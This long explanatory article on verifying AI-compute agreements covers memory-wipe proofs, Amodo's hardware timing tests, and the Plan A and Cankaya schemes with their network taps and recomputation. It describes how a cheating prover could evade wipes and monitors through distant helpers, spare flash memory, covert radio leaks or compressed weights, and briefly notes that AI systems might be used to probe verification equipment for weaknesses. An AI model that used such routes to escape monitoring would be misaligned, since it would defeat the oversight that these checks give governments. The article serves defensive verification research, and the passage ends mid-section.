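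In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues designed a graph that a device can label "in place", using hardly any more memory than the finished labels occupy. Their test program took up 3.4 KB.

### Setting the deadline

The cheat in the example failed because four hashes took too long. Let *q* be the number of hashes that a cheat can calculate before the deadline, and *γ* the number needed to rebuild a missing label. The method works only if

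*q* < *γ*.

Bursuc and colleagues require a graph with many labels that are slow to recompute, because the verifier asks for one label at a time and might never pick the slow one if there were only one. Suppose the device should store *m* labels. Whichever *k* nodes are removed from the graph, where *k* is less than *m*, at least *m* − *k* of the nodes whose labels the device should store must still have a path of at least *γ* nodes leading to them. They call this property depth-robustness. The removed nodes stand for the labels that a cheat has kept, and the path is the chain of hashes needed to rebuild a missing one. A cheat who keeps 90 percent of the required number of labels will then fail at least 10 percent of the challenges.

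The deadline has to leave enough time for the challenge to reach the machine, the machine to look up the answer in memory, and the reply to return. If that takes a millisecond and a fast processor can compute ten million sequential hashes a second, *q* is 10,000. Bursuc and colleagues' main graph easily satisfies the condition, because its *γ* is at least half the number of stored labels. With 32-byte labels, that would be about 300 billion for Clymer's rack.

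The drawback is the time needed to calculate the filling. By the paper's formula, a memory of about 18 TB would need some 3,100 hashes per label. The paper's lighter version divides the memory into groups of 16 labels and needs only about 46 hashes per label, but its *γ* is just 16. That is fine for a slow sensor, but a modern processor can probably do 15 hashes in a few microseconds, so the verifier would have to set an extremely short deadline. Larger groups would allow a longer deadline but require more hashing.

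An accelerator can calculate thousands of hashes at once, but not those along a path, because each one needs the result of the one before. The theorem still counts every hash towards *q*, so to apply it to accelerators, designers would need either a very large *γ* or a version of the proof that counts only successive hashes.

### Keeping out helpers

The test doesn't prove that a machine's memory has been erased if another computer can store the data meant to fill that memory and send the right answers. Perito and Tsudik therefore assume that the machine communicates only with the verifier during the test, which later researchers call the isolation assumption. They suggest that the verifier could enforce this by jamming the machine's radio contact with anyone else.

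In *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, Trujillo-Rasua (2019) objects that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal in some radio bands. He uses response times instead. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a time *t* must have come from at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. An answer within a microsecond, for example, came from at most 150 metres away. The verifier then only has to assume that any helper is farther away than that. Trujillo-Rasua proved that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because no protocol can resist a helper who may be at any distance. He also proved that for every minimum distance above zero, some protocol works.

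His proof treats messages as indivisible symbols, so it can't give the probability that a device cheats successfully or how much memory it could keep. He also missed a weakness that Bursuc and colleagues later found. The answers in his protocol depend on earlier challenges, so a device can drop data that no later challenge could reach. Bursuc and colleagues avoid this by picking each challenge at random from the whole memory, independently of earlier ones.

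Bursuc and colleagues also gave the first proofs with actual probabilities that don't need isolation. They consider two cheats working together, the device itself and a distant helper with unlimited computing power and memory. The helper sees every challenge and can even rewrite the device's memory between rounds. The only thing it can't do is act between a challenge and the answer. If the device uses enough memory for only *M*′ of the *m* labels, its chance of passing *r* rounds is at most

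(*M*′/*m*)<sup>*r*</sup>

plus a tiny allowance for lucky guesses. In their example, a device with 100 KB of memory hides 6 KB of malicious software. After 112 rounds, its chance of passing is below one in a thousand.

A wireless sensor on a table is easy to isolate from other devices that could store data for it. In a data centre, such a device could be in the next rack, so plans for AI servers need another way to tell local memory from remote memory.

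### What the proofs take for granted

The table compares the main versions. An "ideal hash function" gives a random output for each new input, and the only way to learn an output is to calculate it. Cryptographers call this the random oracle model.

| Protocol | What the verifier sends | What the proof relies on | Distant helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, all data returned | As much data as the memory holds | No limit on computing power | Ruled out by assumption |
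| Perito and Tsudik, fingerprint returned | As much data as the memory holds | A strong authentication code | Ruled out by assumption |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | A short seed | An ideal hash function | Ruled out by assumption |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | As much data as the memory holds | No limit on computing power | Allowed |
| Bursuc and colleagues, two graph versions | A short seed | An ideal hash function | Allowed |

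No real hash function is ideal, although good ones have held up well in practice. A closely related method, called a proof of space, shows that a computer has set aside storage. Ball and Guan know of no earlier proof of space that avoids both an ideal hash function and assumptions made up for the purpose. They constructed one from more standard assumptions in complexity theory, but present it as a demonstration that this is possible, not as a practical protocol.

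The pebbling game may be a less reliable guide than researchers had hoped. In the game, a cheat either keeps a label whole or loses it, but a real program can combine labels. For example, it can add two labels together bit by bit (XOR), store the result in the space of one, and recover either label once it has the other. *Separating the Pebbling Model from the Random Oracle Model* (de Rezende, Engström and Reyzin, 2026) constructs proofs of space for which a program that combines labels does significantly better than any player of the game. *When Pebbles Are Not Atomic* (2026) examines a case closer to a memory challenge, in which the player prepares a memory state and then must answer one random request. It also finds a gap between players that can combine labels and players that can't.

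These results don't break the protocols of Bursuc and colleagues, whose proofs allow a cheat to process and store labels in any way. However, their simpler bound for the graph versions assumes that the cheat never guesses, either in its answers or in its inputs to the hash function. Without this assumption the bound is weaker, especially for large memories. For Clymer's rack, with 32-byte labels and time for 1,000 hashes, the weaker bound would guarantee nothing unless more than about 19 percent of the memory (3.7 TB) was missing. No known attack exploits this gap, and Bursuc and colleagues leave closing it to future work. Longer labels would also shrink the gap, but they would make every answer larger.

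### How many challenges a verifier needs

A verifier who asks for only some of the data needs to know how many challenges are enough. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the required data is missing and the cheat can't rebuild it in time. A random challenge misses the gap with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* independent challenges all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To detect the gap with probability *p*, the verifier needs

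1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ *p*, which gives *n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*).

For small gaps and 95 percent confidence, the number of checks needed is about 3/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of memory missing. Perito and Tsudik use the same reasoning for a sensor with 1 percent of its memory blocks missing. They report that 512 checks would detect this with probability 99.94 percent, but their formula gives 99.4 percent.

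The table shows how many challenges it takes to detect gaps of various sizes in Clymer's rack, including one the size of the 1 GB model he wants to exclude.

| Missing from 19.2 TB | Challenges for 95% | Challenges for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 TB (10%) | 29 | 66 |
| 192 GB (1%) | 299 | 688 |
| 1 GB | About 57,500 | About 132,600 |
| 30 MB | About 1.9 million | About 4.4 million |

With 32-byte answers, 57,500 challenges produce less than 2 MB of data, which is easy to transmit, but the time needed depends on the connection. Bursuc and colleagues estimate that 128 rounds over Bluetooth would take about ten seconds. At that rate, 57,500 rounds would take 75 minutes. If each round took 100 microseconds over a fast cable, they would take about six seconds. Even at that speed, detecting a gap of 30 MB, the amount that could arrive between wipes in Clymer's scheme, would take more than three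 minutes.

The formula assumes that the cheater leaves out whole blocks. For random data, the proof by Bursuc and colleagues also covers cleverer ways of saving space, but it gives a useful bound only if more than roughly one bit per block is missing. With 32-byte blocks, that is 75 GB for the rack, far more than the 1 GB model. The threshold is so high because the proof greatly overestimates the number of ways to choose which blocks to get wrong. A more careful count gives about 61,000 challenges for 1 GB, so the simple formula is nearly right for random data.

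A verifier who wipes a server every few minutes could also use fewer challenges each time. About 2,000 would have a 10 percent chance of detecting a missing gigabyte, and a cheater's overall risk of being caught would grow with every wipe they tried to evade.

### Memory outside the test

Correct answers show that the machine has at least as much memory as the verifier filled, but they don't rule out more, so no number of challenges will reveal a disk missing from the inventory. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has changed the hardware, and they note that software checks can't work against someone who has. That assumption is reasonable if the cheat is a virus, but if it is a state that owns the machines, the verifier has to physically inspect the hardware instead.

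The test also leaves out some memory that the verifier knows about. Perito and Tsudik exclude regions that control the device's components, and the program that carries out the test needs a little working memory, only 200 bytes in their simplest version. They propose to include this working memory in the fingerprint, because the verifier can work out what it should contain. Working out the expected contents would be much harder for the drivers and firmware of an AI server. According to samdorey, a prover with many disks and servers must also wipe them all at the same time, since it could otherwise move data from one that is still waiting to one that has already passed.

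A proof of erasure does not show that every copy of the old data is gone. In the model used by Bursuc and colleagues, the distant helper has unlimited memory, so it may hold a full copy of everything that was on the device. Their theorem guarantees only that the device itself had no room for the data during the test. The helper could send the copy back a minute later, so the bandwidth limit has to stay in force long after the last challenge.

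## Tests of memory wiping on real machines

Amodo Design, a hardware firm that builds prototypes for checking AI agreements, tested the method of Bursuc and colleagues in 2026. It began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, then used a server with Nvidia H200 accelerators. In a post for the firm, samdorey estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's newer GB200 machines would take about 24 hours including its disks and 43 minutes without them. Amodo scaled up both figures from tests on smaller hardware.

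### Getting at the memory

An ordinary program can't choose where in physical memory its data goes. The operating system gives the program "virtual" addresses and decides which physical location each one refers to. When memory runs short, the system moves some data to a disk and brings it back later, so a program can seem to fill the whole memory while part of its data is on the disk.

Linux has a file that gives direct access to physical memory, but most standard versions disable it because malware could abuse it. Even with the file enabled, Linux kept halting Amodo's wiping program, moving its data to disk or shutting it down to get memory back. Building the program into the kernel, the core of the operating system, solved this because the program can stop data from moving to disk from there. But the machine crashes if the operating system then needs memory that the program has taken.

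For the Raspberry Pi, Amodo made a minimal version of Linux that left out even the display drivers. The program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of RAM and all of an attached solid-state disk, though slowly. Roughly 100 MB of RAM remained unwiped, over three times the 30 MB that could arrive between wipes in Clymer's scheme. The hardest part was working out which memory the program could safely overwrite.

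The Pi loaded its software over the network each time it started, mainly for the convenience of Amodo's engineers. A verifier could use the same setup to supply the software. The verifier would then know what the unwiped memory should contain and could include that memory in the check.

### A hash for each processor

Amodo's server had a 32-core AMD processor as well as the H200s. The firm compared several hash functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, because the method hashes short inputs and most hash functions are designed for long ones. BLAKE3 was the only sensible choice for the accelerators, which can do many of its calculations in parallel. On the AMD processor, Dual-AES-PRF was much faster, because the processor has built-in instructions for AES encryption. Amodo therefore used BLAKE3 for the high-bandwidth memory and Dual-AES-PRF for RAM and disks. Using two functions also makes it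 harder to cheat by having one kind of processor recalculate labels for the other's memory.

Dual-AES-PRF may be a weak point. The security proof needs an ideal hash function, but Dual-AES-PRF is a pseudorandom function, designed to look random to someone who doesn't know its key, and the prover has to know the key to calculate the labels. The proof therefore doesn't automatically apply, although samdorey says that the function meets the requirement. Using BLAKE3 everywhere would avoid the question but take longer.

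### From 61 hours to 43 minutes

Amodo first worked out the time for a single graph covering 130 GiB of memory (1 GiB is about 1.07 GB). At 32 bytes each, that is 4.4 billion labels. Every one of them has to be "robust", meaning slow to recalculate from whatever other labels a cheat might have kept. To get that many robust labels, the machine must calculate 9.1 trillion labels in total and overwrite nearly all of them. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes per second, the time is

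9.1 × 10<sup>12</sup> / (40.9 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 222,000 seconds,

or over 61 hours. Amodo's original post had dropped part of the rule that only robust labels count, so its wipe times were wrong. The figures here come from the corrected version.

The remedy was to split the memory into chunks and give each chunk its own small graph. The minimum chunk size depends on the deadline for answering a challenge. Amodo allowed one millisecond, in which a cheat could calculate 40,900 hashes at the speed above. Rebuilding a missing label must take more hashes than that, and the design requires this number to be a power of two. Amodo chose 65,536 for RAM and 32,768 for the accelerators. Each chunk contains about that many labels, so it takes up 2 MiB of RAM or 1 MiB of high-bandwidth memory.

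The number of labels calculated per label kept grows with the square of the logarithm of the chunk's size, so it falls from about 2,084 for the single graph to about 500 for a RAM chunk. Chunking therefore cuts the work to roughly a quarter. The machine can also fill many chunks at once. Amodo used 32 threads on the main processor while the accelerators filled their own memory. It timed this on its own hardware and scaled the results to the memory in a GB200 compute tray, one of the flat servers that slide into a rack, which gave an estimate of 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes.

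Such small chunks may be safe in practice, but the theorem of Bursuc and colleagues doesn't cover them. By the same rule, filling the 141 GB of an H200 takes about 2 trillion hashes. To finish within 43 minutes, the accelerator must do more than 700 million a second, or 700,000 in the millisecond allowed for an answer, far more than the 32,768 needed to rebuild a label. The theorem counts every hash, even though an accelerator can't use all this speed on one missing label.

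A shorter deadline could fix this. Amodo's one-millisecond deadline is deliberately long, since reading memory takes about 100 nanoseconds and fast data-centre switches add only microseconds. With a ten-microsecond deadline, an H200 at that speed could calculate fewer than 8,000 hashes, so the theorem's condition would hold again for a single accelerator.

The 43 minutes covers only the filling. Amodo had not yet calculated how long the challenges would take, but it expects the slow part to be the verifier working out the right answers. Chunks help here too, because the verifier only has to compute the ones it will ask about, but one RAM chunk still takes about 33 million hashes, or 0.8 seconds at Amodo's measured speed. At that speed, the 57,500 challenges needed to find a missing gigabyte in Clymer's example rack would take around 13 hours. The verifier could do this work beforehand and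 on several machines, so it needn't prolong the wipe.

### Why disks take so long

Amodo's test disk held 1 TB and had an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. It reached that speed for about the first 12 GiB, then slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Filling the disk took about an hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB per second.

The cause is a small, fast area that takes in new data first, about 30 GB on most disks of this size. Someone saving ordinary files may never fill it, but a wipe has to write to the entire disk, so nearly all of it happens at the slower speed. At 160 MiB per second, wiping the 15 TB of storage in a GB200 system would take about 25 hours. Even at the advertised speed, it would take just over an hour, longer than wiping the rest of the tray.

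Amodo plans to try writing to several disks at once. Four equal disks could cut the 25 hours to about six if the machine can calculate labels quickly enough, which is doubtful without help from the accelerators. If the machine calculates 500 labels for each one it stores, supplying a single disk at 160 MiB per second takes about 2.6 billion hashes per second, over 60 times the speed in Amodo's 61-hour calculation. samdorey mentions using the accelerators to generate the disks' labels if hashing becomes the bottleneck. Amodo also wants to look into "partial" or "cumulative" wipes, which erase only some of the system each time, and into data centres that keep storage apart from the trays.

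### Wiping everything at once

All the memory in a machine has to hold its filler data at the same time, or the prover could move data around during the wipe. Amodo handles this on a single machine by assigning labels to all the memory and disk space before the first challenge. It then picks locations at random from the whole, so the prover can't predict whether the next challenge will be about RAM or a disk.

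The slow disks also delay the accelerators. An accelerator that finishes filling its memory after 43 minutes has to keep that data in place until the challenges are over, so it can't go back to work while the disks are still filling. How long the whole machine is out of use therefore depends on its slowest device.

The same applies to trays in a rack, since inspectors may not be able to observe the fast links between them. But different racks can be wiped at different times, as long as the bandwidth limit between them holds. The bound given earlier, *S* ≤ *R* + *BT*, already assumes that some other machine has a copy of the forbidden data, and limits only how much of it can come back. A data centre could therefore keep most of its racks running while it wiped a few.

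### How much the wipe leaves behind

Estimates of the memory left after a wipe range from less than 1 GiB to more than 100 TB, because they count different things. The lower figure is Amodo's target for the memory used by software that has to keep running. The firm thinks it should be able to reach this target with a minimal version of Linux, but it still has to reduce the memory that the accelerators' drivers use.

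The higher figure comes from a commentator's reading of Amodo's list of the memory in a GB200 system. Solid-state disks contain more flash memory than they make available, partly to replace cells that wear out. A server can't normally address this spare memory, but an owner who can change the disk's firmware might be able to use it. The commentator, who was somewhat unsure of the reading, took Amodo's figure for unwipeable memory to apply to each device and calculated about 110 TB for a full rack. That is more than a fifth of the 500 TB that Amodo says a wipe has to fill in a rack. Amodo's correction doesn't explain the disagreement, since it concerned how long a wipe takes, not how much memory it misses.

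Both figures could be right for the same rack. If the rack had no disks, the spare flash would no longer matter and the software would be the main concern. Even then, Amodo's target of 1 GiB is slightly more than the 1 GB model that Clymer wants a wipe to exclude. If the target applies to each tray, the 18 trays of a GB200 rack could keep 18 GiB in total. Network switches would add to this, and Amodo lists how to wipe them as an open question.

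### Sending the filling instead

Amodo could have had the verifier send random data instead of making the machine calculate its own. samdorey gives the transfer time as the drawback of sending, estimating that 500 TB would take two to three hours to reach a rack over a 400-gigabit link. But the corrected timings weaken the case for calculating, because if the disks need a day to write the data, a link that delivers it in three hours wouldn't slow them down.

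Sending the data also looks better without disks. The same link could fill the 19.2 TB of high-bandwidth memory in Clymer's rack in about six and a half minutes. It would take 15 minutes if the rack also had 25 TB of ordinary RAM, roughly the amount that comes with 100 accelerators in DGX H100 servers. The verifier could then ask for random samples, and the proof would no longer depend on the hash function or on how many hashes a cheat can calculate. However, the rack would need a fast connection exempt from the normal bandwidth cap, like the one Clymer wants for reloading approved models.

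Gil-Pons and colleagues tested much smaller devices and found that either approach can be faster. They ran seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers, connected by Bluetooth to a laptop about a metre away that acted as the verifier. The table gives the total time for six of them, each with its fastest hash function. The seventh, by Karame and Li, took almost exactly as long as Perito and Tsudik's.

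| Protocol | Where the filling comes from | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | Verifier | 2.9 s | 2.4 s | 23.2 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | Verifier | 6.8 s | 6.8 s | 29.7 s |
| Dziembowski and colleagues | Device | 10.0 s | 3.2 s | 1.9 s |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | Device | 16.7 s | 5.1 s | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, main graph | Device | 31.1 s | 13.3 s | 8.7 s |
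| Bursuc and colleagues, lighter graph | Device | 18.3 s | 9.3 s | 7.2 s |

On the two slower devices, which had a simple Bluetooth module, sending the data was the fastest method. The CC2652 has a faster processor, but its more complex Bluetooth software passed each message through several layers, so calculating was much faster than sending. The protocols by Bursuc and colleagues needed 71 rounds of questions to show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that the device had erased 90 percent of the memory. On the CC2652, filling the memory with the lighter graph took 0.6 seconds, and communication took nearly all of the other 6.6 seconds.

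The measured times are a poor guide to wiping times in a data centre, because the experiments erased at most 8 KB, from a fixed block that the researchers had set aside. Erasing more risked overwriting memory that the program was using. In a data centre too, the best method depends on how fast the connection is compared with the processor. An AI server has a very fast processor, but its connection is even faster relative to the hashing that these graphs require.

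The choice of hash function also mattered a great deal on the small devices. On the FR5994, the protocol by Dziembowski and colleagues filled the memory in 3.1 seconds with a hash that used the chip's AES hardware, and in 80.5 seconds with Ascon, a function designed for small devices. A faster function could leave more memory unerased. BLAKE3 was the fastest of the well-studied functions on that device, but its code took up about 24 KB, twelve times the amount of memory erased. On a server with terabytes of memory, 24 KB would be negligible.

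### How much working time a wipe costs

If a machine works for a time *t* between wipes and each wipe takes *w*, the share of time it loses is

*w* / (*w* + *t*).

The table applies this to Amodo's two estimates and to the 15 minutes calculated above for sending the data. It leaves out the time for the challenges, for restarting the normal software and for reloading the model, so the real losses would be higher.

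| Work between wipes | Data sent, no disks (15 minutes) | Data calculated, no disks (43 minutes) | With disks (24 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 75% | 90% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 20% | 42% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 15% | 86% |
| 1 day | 1% | 3% | 50% |

A daily wipe without disks would take up little of the machines' time, but *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* calls for wipes "every few minutes". At that frequency, Amodo's method would leave the machines idle most of the time. If the machines worked for five minutes between wipes, each wipe could take no more than about 33 seconds to keep the lost time to 10 percent. Amodo's estimate is nearly 80 times as long.

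Longer intervals between wipes might be enough for some purposes. Under Clymer's cap of 100 KB per second, the 3 GB part of a model in his example takes more than eight hours to arrive. Wiping the machines after every four hours of work would take up 15 percent of their time and let in only about 1.4 GB between wipes. But a smaller part of a model or a useful set of extra weights could still get through, and an experiment could run uninterrupted for four hours instead of five minutes. With a cap of 10 MB per second, 144 GB could arrive in four hours, so the wipes would achieve very little.

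### Checking memory while the machine works

A test that runs alongside normal work would avoid most of this downtime. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tried to infer what an accelerator is doing from how quickly it answers challenges, without trusting the chip or its server. Three of their four tests give the chip puzzles and measure how much other work delays its answers. Larger language models running on the same chip caused longer delays, but the puzzles used a lot of power and slowed the models.

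The fourth is closer to a proof of erasure. The researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB memory with random data. At random moments, about a minute apart on average, they sent the H100 a new number and asked for a result that depended on both the number and the stored data. If the data had moved to the server's ordinary RAM, the H100 had to fetch it over a slower connection. In 550 measurements, this added more than 350 milliseconds, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion weights, which was too big for the H100's memory, part of the random data spilled into RAM, and they could detect this from the delay.

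The test used almost no extra power and hardly slowed the models that fitted alongside it. However, it reserved three-quarters of the accelerator's memory for data with no other use. An inference server needs that space for its model, so this version would suit an idle machine better than a busy one. Using the approved weights as the stored data, as the commenter on Clymer's essay suggested, would avoid the waste. But trained weights are easier to compress than random data, so the verifier would have to allow for the memory a cheater could free by compressing them.

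Small gaps would also be much harder to detect. Monfared and colleagues estimate the delay as the amount of displaced data divided by the speed of the connection. At about 64 GB per second, a typical speed for the link between an H100 and its server, a missing gigabyte would add 16 milliseconds, but a missing 30 MB would add only about half a millisecond. Normal network variation could hide a delay that short. A cheat might also keep the data on a neighbouring accelerator in the same rack, which would shorten the delay because the links between accelerators are several times faster than the link to RAM.

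Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as signs of how a chip is being used, not as proof, and give no rates for false alarms or missed violations. Their test treats the server's RAM only as a slower place to keep data. It can show that one block of data is in the accelerator's memory but not that the rest of the server is empty, so it could supplement a wipe but not replace one.

The researchers moved data to slower memory to see whether the test would detect it. Amodo's tests and those of Gil-Pons and colleagues measured only how fast and how completely a machine could be wiped when nobody was trying to keep data back. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that Amodo's own review of the field lists testing against cheats among the least developed areas. Lucid plans an 18-month project in which one group builds verification equipment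 and another tries to break it. According to *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a network tap, the same review rated the prospects of memory wipes "uncertain".

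## Two verification plans that include memory wipes

A wipe that takes 43 minutes or more is too slow to be the only check on an agreement, so two plans from 2026 combine it with other measures. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, makes wipes a regular step in a scheme that allows inference but not training. Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes mainly recording network traffic, with optional memory tests.

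### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a future in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, governments let the world's stock of accelerators grow but tightly restrict research into better algorithms. One author explains that a secret project can pick up new algorithms from elsewhere, but not accelerators. The world would then have a huge number of accelerators that may run approved models but must not train new ones.

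Racks in a large data centre usually sit on two networks. The back-end network carries gradients between racks during training, and some large objects during inference. The front-end network carries prompts, answers and occasionally a model to load. Plan A restricts the declared racks in five steps:

1. Inspectors remove the back-end network.
2. They cap the traffic on the front-end link.
3. They wipe each rack's memory at intervals.
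4. The rack reloads only models from an approved list.
5. Network taps record what enters and leaves, and a separate computer recomputes a sample of the outputs.

The authors call this an inference-only retrofit because it adds equipment to existing data centres. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post on research priorities, says that parts of the retrofit are in progress but that it needs more work.

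Removing the back-end network would achieve little without the cap. The commentator who calculated that 110 TB of spare flash could survive a wipe also reviewed the rest of the plan in mid-2026, and estimated that each rack's back-end network carries about 4 TB per second and its front-end network 1 TB per second. These are rough figures from ChatGPT, but even at a tenth of that front-end speed, the gradients of a trillion-weight model would cross the front-end network in ten seconds, about as long as a training step. The commentator therefore suggested a cap of 10 MB per second.

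Inference would have to change a little, because some systems move the working data of a long conversation between racks over the back-end network. The commentator thinks developers could probably rewrite their software to keep this data in one rack. Otherwise, inspectors could leave small groups of racks connected, but would then have to wipe each group as a single machine.

### How strict the controls need to be

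Slowing training on declared machines helps only until hidden machines matter more than the declared ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If China had a fifth of the world's AI compute, that would be 0.5 to 7 percent of China's own compute.

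Suppose that a state hides a fraction *h* of its accelerators and that the controls make training on the rest *s* times slower. The share of its computing power still available for forbidden training is

*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*.

If *h* is 0.5 percent, a hundredfold slowdown leaves 1.5 percent and a thousandfold slowdown leaves 0.6 percent. If *h* is 7 percent, they leave 7.9 and 7.1 percent, so the stricter controls gain almost nothing. The commentator aimed for a thousandfold slowdown, which makes sense only if *h* is at the optimistic end of the estimate.

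The project's median estimate was that the hidden machines would be equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone detects them. At the speed MIRI assumed for its draft treaty, that many H100s would on their own reach the treaty's upper threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 11 minutes.

### Why wipe a rack if its outputs are checked?

The commentator asked why a rack's memory should matter if the verifier can check every bit the rack sends out. A forbidden model would be of little use to its owner if it could never leave the rack or influence anything outside it.

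One of Plan A's authors replied that wipes are mostly a second line of defence. Recomputation might miss a small share of false outputs, and data might leave by a route the taps don't cover, such as a radio signal. A wipe limits how much forbidden work a rack could build up and then leak slowly through such a gap.

The author also worried about incoming traffic, because a hidden cluster that trained on data from the declared racks, as in Clymer's example, would need to send those racks updated weights. Text prompts could carry little of this data, but AI systems that watch a screen or control a robot take in video. An hour of video at 1 MB per second is 3.6 GB, more than the 3 GB part of a model in Clymer's example. An agreement that raised the cap to allow video would need more frequent wipes to keep the same limit on how much data a rack can carry forward.

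The commentator ended up fairly positive about wipes. Combined with a bandwidth cap, wipes could slow training a great deal without requiring either side to share secrets. The practical objection was that existing methods take too long and leave too much memory untouched.

A successful wipe also destroys forbidden data that nobody suspects is there, although it can't recover what has already left. Recomputation only reveals a false output after the event. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, worries that detecting a violation could take several days and that the violator might by then have a decisive lead. He thinks reliable detection would be especially hard if the violator could use millions of capable AI systems to search the verification equipment for weaknesses.

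### Untested ideas for faster wipes

Plan A's author suggested three changes to the wipes. All of them are untested.

One option is to keep disks outside the racks and reload approved models from a shared store over a fast link. This would remove the spare flash memory and the slowest part of a wipe, so Amodo's 43-minute estimate would apply. Inspectors would have to make sure that racks could only read from the store, because a rack that could write to it could save data there before a wipe.

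Another idea is to cut the power to the rack instead of filling its memory. Firmware chips would keep their contents. To be sure that the other memory had lost power for long enough, inspectors would need to control the power supply and check the servers for batteries. The evidence would come from physical inspection rather than mathematical proof, but the verifier still wouldn't have to trust the accelerators.

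The most ambitious suggestion is to reuse the back-end cables to connect the racks to a few servers that the verifier controls. A server would pick a rack at random, fill its memory with random data and check that the same data came back. The author guessed that this would take minutes. At 4 TB per second, the 44 TB of high-bandwidth memory and RAM in Clymer's example rack would take 11 seconds to fill and another 11 to read back. But one server would need eighty 400-gigabit connections to send data at that rate, and would have to generate the random data just as fast.

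A few servers may not be enough either. If each wipe occupied a server for a minute, the verifier would need 200 servers to wipe 1,000 racks every five minutes. Choosing racks purely at random also makes the intervals uneven. With an average of five minutes between wipes, about 5 percent of the intervals would be longer than 15 minutes. The prover couldn't predict the long intervals, but the verifier couldn't be certain how much a rack had taken in since its last wipe. Inspectors would also have to check that the cables led only to the verifier's servers, because connecting the racks to each other would restore the network that Plan A removes.

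### Recomputing a sample

In the last step, the prover pairs the inputs in the recorded traffic with the outputs they produced, such as the prompts and answers in one conversation. The verifier then picks a random sample of these pairs to recompute.

The commentator objected that a training program's outputs are just as "correct" as an inference program's, since running either program again gives the same result. Plan A's author answered that the program and the weights must both be on an approved list. The verifier then doesn't have to judge whether unfamiliar code is training a model, which no method can do reliably for every possible program.

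The sample can be small. Suppose the recomputing machines have 1 percent of the data centre's computing power but need ten times as much computing for each task because they use different chips. They can then check one output in 1,000. A prover who falsified 1,000 outputs would have a 37 percent chance of escaping detection, and one who falsified 3,000 would have a 5 percent chance. The verifier must also limit how much computing each output may involve, or a few undetected false outputs could hide a lot of work.

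Recomputation might do part of a wipe's job. Under a recent proposal called compartmentalisation, the prover has to be able to reproduce each output from the approved model, a small input and a limited amount of computing. A conversation of a million tokens is about 2 MB of input. A co-author estimated the training state of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, at 10 to 20 TB, which is at least five million times as much. If a rack's outputs depended on a training state that large, the prover could not reproduce them from 2 MB of input. However, the training state could still remain in the rack's memory and leave by a route the taps don't cover.

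### Cankaya's plan: record everything, check samples later

Cankaya presents *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* as a working draft and asks specialists to point out flaws. The plan separates collecting evidence from judging it. Network taps hash all traffic entering or leaving a group of accelerators. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the traffic. A good hash function makes it practically impossible to find other data with the same hash, so the prover can't change the record later. Months later, the verifier can pick some hashes at random and require the matching data.

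*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes the taps in more detail. The taps would go on every wire that carries information between the data centre and the outside world. The two sides don't need to agree on a chip they both trust, because separate processors, each trusted by only one side, calculate the same hashes and compare them. The design also includes a filter that removes messages hidden in the timing or address labels of the traffic.

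Unlike Plan A, Cankaya's plan can leave the fast network in place within a group of a few hundred accelerators. The taps monitor only the slower links around the group, which makes them cheaper and interferes less with inference. But inspectors then have to wipe the whole group at once, whereas they can wipe Plan A's isolated racks at different times.

The plan depends on exact recomputation, because a cheat could otherwise hide data in the small differences between honest outputs of the same computation. These differences arise because accelerators round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. Cankaya argues that another computer can reproduce the exact result if the prover records the type of chip, the weights, the software, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. He has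 demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights, using software he hadn't optimised for speed. If it also works for the largest models, it would remove most of the 1 percent tolerance that worried Clymer.

### Two uses of a memory challenge

Cankaya treats memory challenges as an optional second source of evidence, alongside taps that record what passes through a cable. A memory challenge tests what a machine holds at a given moment. The equipment for it must sit much closer to the memory than a tap does, possibly with one device per server, which could be expensive.

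The verifier can use a challenge to check that a rack holds particular data. If the prover claims that the rack holds the weights of an approved model, for example, the verifier could ask for a few of those weights at random. This doesn't show that the rack holds no other data. One copy of DeepSeek-R1 takes up 1.3 TB at two bytes per weight, so it would leave 93 percent of the high-bandwidth memory in Clymer's rack unaccounted for.

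The other use, proof of secure erasure, is to check that no free space is left. Cankaya points out that this is a special case of checking that data is present, where the data fills the whole memory.

Filling the memory also prevents a way of cheating on the simpler test. A machine that is supposed to hold certain data could instead fetch it from elsewhere shortly before an expected challenge. If the data takes up all the memory and the verifier chooses the location unpredictably, the machine has nowhere to put the fetched data in advance.

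### Telling one server's memory from another's

A correct answer might come from a neighbouring server. Modern networks let one server read another's memory directly, without involving the other server's main processor, so the delay is very short. Cankaya gives these typical times, from which the last column follows:

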